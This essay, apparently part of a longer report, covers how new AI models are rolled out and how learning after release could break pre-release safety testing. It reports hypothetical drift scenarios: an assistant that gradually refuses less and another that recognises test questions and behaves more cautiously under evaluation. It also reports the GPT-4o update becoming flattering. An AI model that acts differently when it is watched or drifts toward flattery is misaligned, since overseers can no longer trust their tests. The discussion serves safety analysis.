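A new model can replace an old one overnight only if the provider has enough chips to run it. If each reply takes k times as much computation, the same chips can produce only 1/k as many replies. Developers pay four times as much per token for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol. Prices track computation only loosely, but if they tracked it exactly, moving all of Sol's traffic to Astra would take about four times as many chips.

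When a new model is in short supply, usage limits divide access among customers. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, OpenAI estimated that Plus subscribers could send 5 to 45 messages to the first Astra in five hours when working with local files, compared with 100 to 900 on the $200 plan. A user with so few messages has access to the new ability but does most of the day's work without it.

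Computing capacity limits add-ons too. Several of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed made a frozen model 10 to 200 times more expensive to run, so a provider could not switch them on for everyone. The GPT-4o update avoided this problem, presumably because further training left the model the same size. A small trained part or a round of post-training can therefore reach users more easily than elaborate software that leaves the weights unchanged.

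Integration takes more time after the provider is ready. Enterprise customers could not use Astra until their administrators enabled it (Infobae, *Fecha de lanzamiento de GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and programmers who used Codex from a command line first had to install a recent version. OpenAI also released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation six days after the version for professional work. These delays are small, but they add up for a company that must also change its own procedures before it can use a new ability. An add-on may need more integration work than a new model if it has to connect to each customer's documents and tools, whereas new weights can often use the same connection as the old ones.

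Safety tests slow both routes, and they are likely to take longest when the gain is large. Astra reached its first customers almost four weeks after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical ability. OpenAI applies that standard to what a model can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability, so an add-on that suddenly gave ordinary models dangerous skills should face similar requirements. This makes a fleet-wide jump harder to achieve, because by definition it requires both a large gain and a fast release, and a careful developer has more reason to wait when the gain is larger.

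Delaying a release does not prevent a jump in capability inside the laboratory. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, cites OpenAI and Anthropic employees who say their companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. Some may never be released. The employees describe much less than Steven Byrnes expects, which is that a new kind of AI will become superintelligent during testing. But their accounts suggest that release dates may be a poor guide to how quickly the most capable systems improve.

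An improvement stays with one company's users until rivals match it, which took about four months in the reasoning case. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, and an open model can match a closed model's scores without being as reliable in daily work. Adoption across companies takes months even when each company could upgrade its own users in days. A fleet-wide jump in the strict sense would therefore require several companies to make the discovery at about the same time, or one company to run most of the fleet.

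### A shared update or a billion private ones

Each rollout above delivered one model to many people. Learning on the job could instead give each user a model with its own weights, which would change the cost of deployment.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and stores a 100-megabyte adapter for each. The total is

1.2 × 10⁹ users × 10⁸ bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ bytes,

or 120 petabytes. A shared update of the same size is one 100-megabyte file, which the provider copies to its servers. The difference looks enormous, but storage alone would not rule out private adapters. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, 120 petabytes would cost roughly $2.4 million a month. A full private copy of a 100-gigabyte model for every user would take a thousand times as much space and is not a realistic option.

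The larger difficulty comes from the way providers serve many people at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process requests in batches, so that each reading of the weights serves every user in the batch. Take a 100-gigabyte model and a batch of 100 users, and ignore the memory that their conversations occupy:

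| What each user has | Weights to read for one token per user |
|---|---|
| The same model | 100 GB |
| The same model and a private adapter of 100 MB | 110 GB |
| A private copy of the whole model | 10,000 GB |

Private adapters add only 10% here if the software computes the shared part for everyone together and each adapter's contribution separately. Merging each adapter into the original weights would create 100 different models, which is the case in the last row. The provider must also fetch each person's adapter when a conversation begins and keep it close to the chips until the conversation ends.

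Private learning needs training as well as storage. A training step on a text takes roughly two to three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, so some services could afford a single pass over each user's conversations, but the expense would be substantial. Better methods, such as self-distillation, require more computation.

Testing may be the hardest part. If a safety test of each adapter took one minute on one chip, testing 1.2 billion of them would occupy about 830,000 chips for a day, and the provider would have to repeat the tests whenever the adapters changed. One minute is also very short for a test meant to reveal dangerous abilities. A provider could test a sample, but the sample might miss the unusual adapters that matter most.

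With a shared update, a provider trains and tests once, and everyone benefits. But the provider has to combine lessons that may conflict and keep one customer's confidential information from reaching another. Shared updates would improve the system for all users with each release, while private adapters would produce separate gains that depend on how much each person uses the system.

The coding company Cursor updates the shared weights of its Tab model several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). The model has a narrow task, suggesting a programmer's next edit, and gets a clear signal each time the programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion. This shows that frequent updates to shared weights are practical, at least where feedback is plentiful and mistakes do little harm.

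### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Developers and government institutes test a model before release on the assumption that users will get the same model. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that learning after release removes this assumption. Evaluators would test one set of weights, and within weeks people would be using another. The article describes three ways in which an imaginary coding assistant could drift from its test results without anyone attacking it:

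- It learns about exploiting security flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers.
- It finds that people who object to a refusal usually have good reasons, and so refuses less and less.
- It comes to recognise the formal style of test questions and behaves more cautiously when it sees them.

Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else a model has learned. If new experience can overwrite old skills, it can also overwrite the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Repeated testing may not help, since a model that learns from every conversation could also learn from the tests.

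The GPT-4o update resembles the second scenario. According to OpenAI, the training used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. But OpenAI did this training before release, froze the weights and tested the result. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong. Freezing a model therefore does not ensure that tests will find its faults, but it did give OpenAI a known earlier version to restore.

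Even a frozen system can come to differ from what evaluators tested. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI believes some critical early reviews missed improvements it had made just before launch. A system with an external memory also changes as the memory fills. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, one frozen model more than doubled its success rate as its memory filled, so a test with an empty store would have understated its later performance. The Oxford article treats memory as the easier case because someone can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. That distinction is fair for repairs, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting the change.

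The article suggests several responses but describes none as fully developed. Regulators could require logs of what a model learns, continuous monitoring, a design that keeps safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, or a new evaluation once the model has changed too much since it was tested. Researchers could also look inside the model to check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals have survived each batch of updates, but current methods for this assume that the model is not changing.

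A rule that limited drift by counting changed weights would miss small edits that have large effects. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Measuring behaviour instead would require more of the testing that the rule was supposed to limit.

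Keeping the learned part in a separate adapter is more promising for rollback, because a provider can remove the adapter. It gives less protection while the adapter is in use, since even a small adapter can change any of the model's behaviour, including its refusals.

The most practical solution for now is to separate learning from release. A developer could collect experience from users, train a copy of the model, freeze it, test it and then release it, perhaps every week. Evaluators would again be testing the model that people use, and the time needed for testing would determine how quickly the model improved. This works for a shared update but helps little with private models, because there are so many of them.

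Existing law has a similar difficulty. Parts of the EU's AI Act and of California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Wilf-Townsend points out that training computation becomes a worse guide to a model's ability if the model keeps improving as people use it. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally, the agent caused the change, but the developer understands the model far better. Wilf-Townsend allows that learning after release may be no more than a better memory, in which case much of the concern would be misplaced.

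### Continual learning in products by late 2026

As of late November 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. Wilf-Townsend knew of none in December 2025, and the Oxford article said a month later that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale. The research has advanced since then.

Google's work shows the gap between a demonstration and a product. On 27 October 2026, almost two years after Titans, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, who had worked on both Titans and Hope, published a method called the sleep framework. During use, the model holds new information in temporary memory. It then goes offline, distils that information into small new groups of weights, clears the temporary memory, and trains on examples it has generated by mixing knowledge from different subjects. When tested on translating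 into a series of unfamiliar languages, the model forgot almost nothing. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the experiments used open models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, nobody outside the team had replicated them, and Google had announced no plans for deployment.

In a preprint of 16 November from six American universities, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights without any conventional training, using a single chip for a few hours. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in five of the eight sessions under the main procedure, the model ended by withdrawing its edit. Every session also began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they are meant to in continual learning.

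Businesses have begun to sell systems that improve without new weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose core business is a system that turns its experience into lasting improvement. Most of what is reaching users is saved memories and revised instructions, which are easy to inspect and reverse, and a person often approves each change. Companies are slower to accept regular weight updates because they need to know that the model has not absorbed bad feedback or lost an old ability, and that they can undo the update if it has. Gradient Flow expects such updates to start with frequent, valuable tasks that give clear feedback, and Cursor's Tab model fits that description well.

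Patel's forecasts have held up better than some more confident ones. He predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026. That has happened in a modest form, if the startups' products count. If the prediction required a leading laboratory to release a model that learns by updating its weights, it had not come true by late November. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but nothing released by late November met that description.

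Outsiders can't be entirely sure how often providers change the models behind their services, because providers disclose little about it. If a laboratory trained on users' experience every week and released the result under the same name, outsiders would find it hard to tell apart from a laboratory that made ordinary updates.
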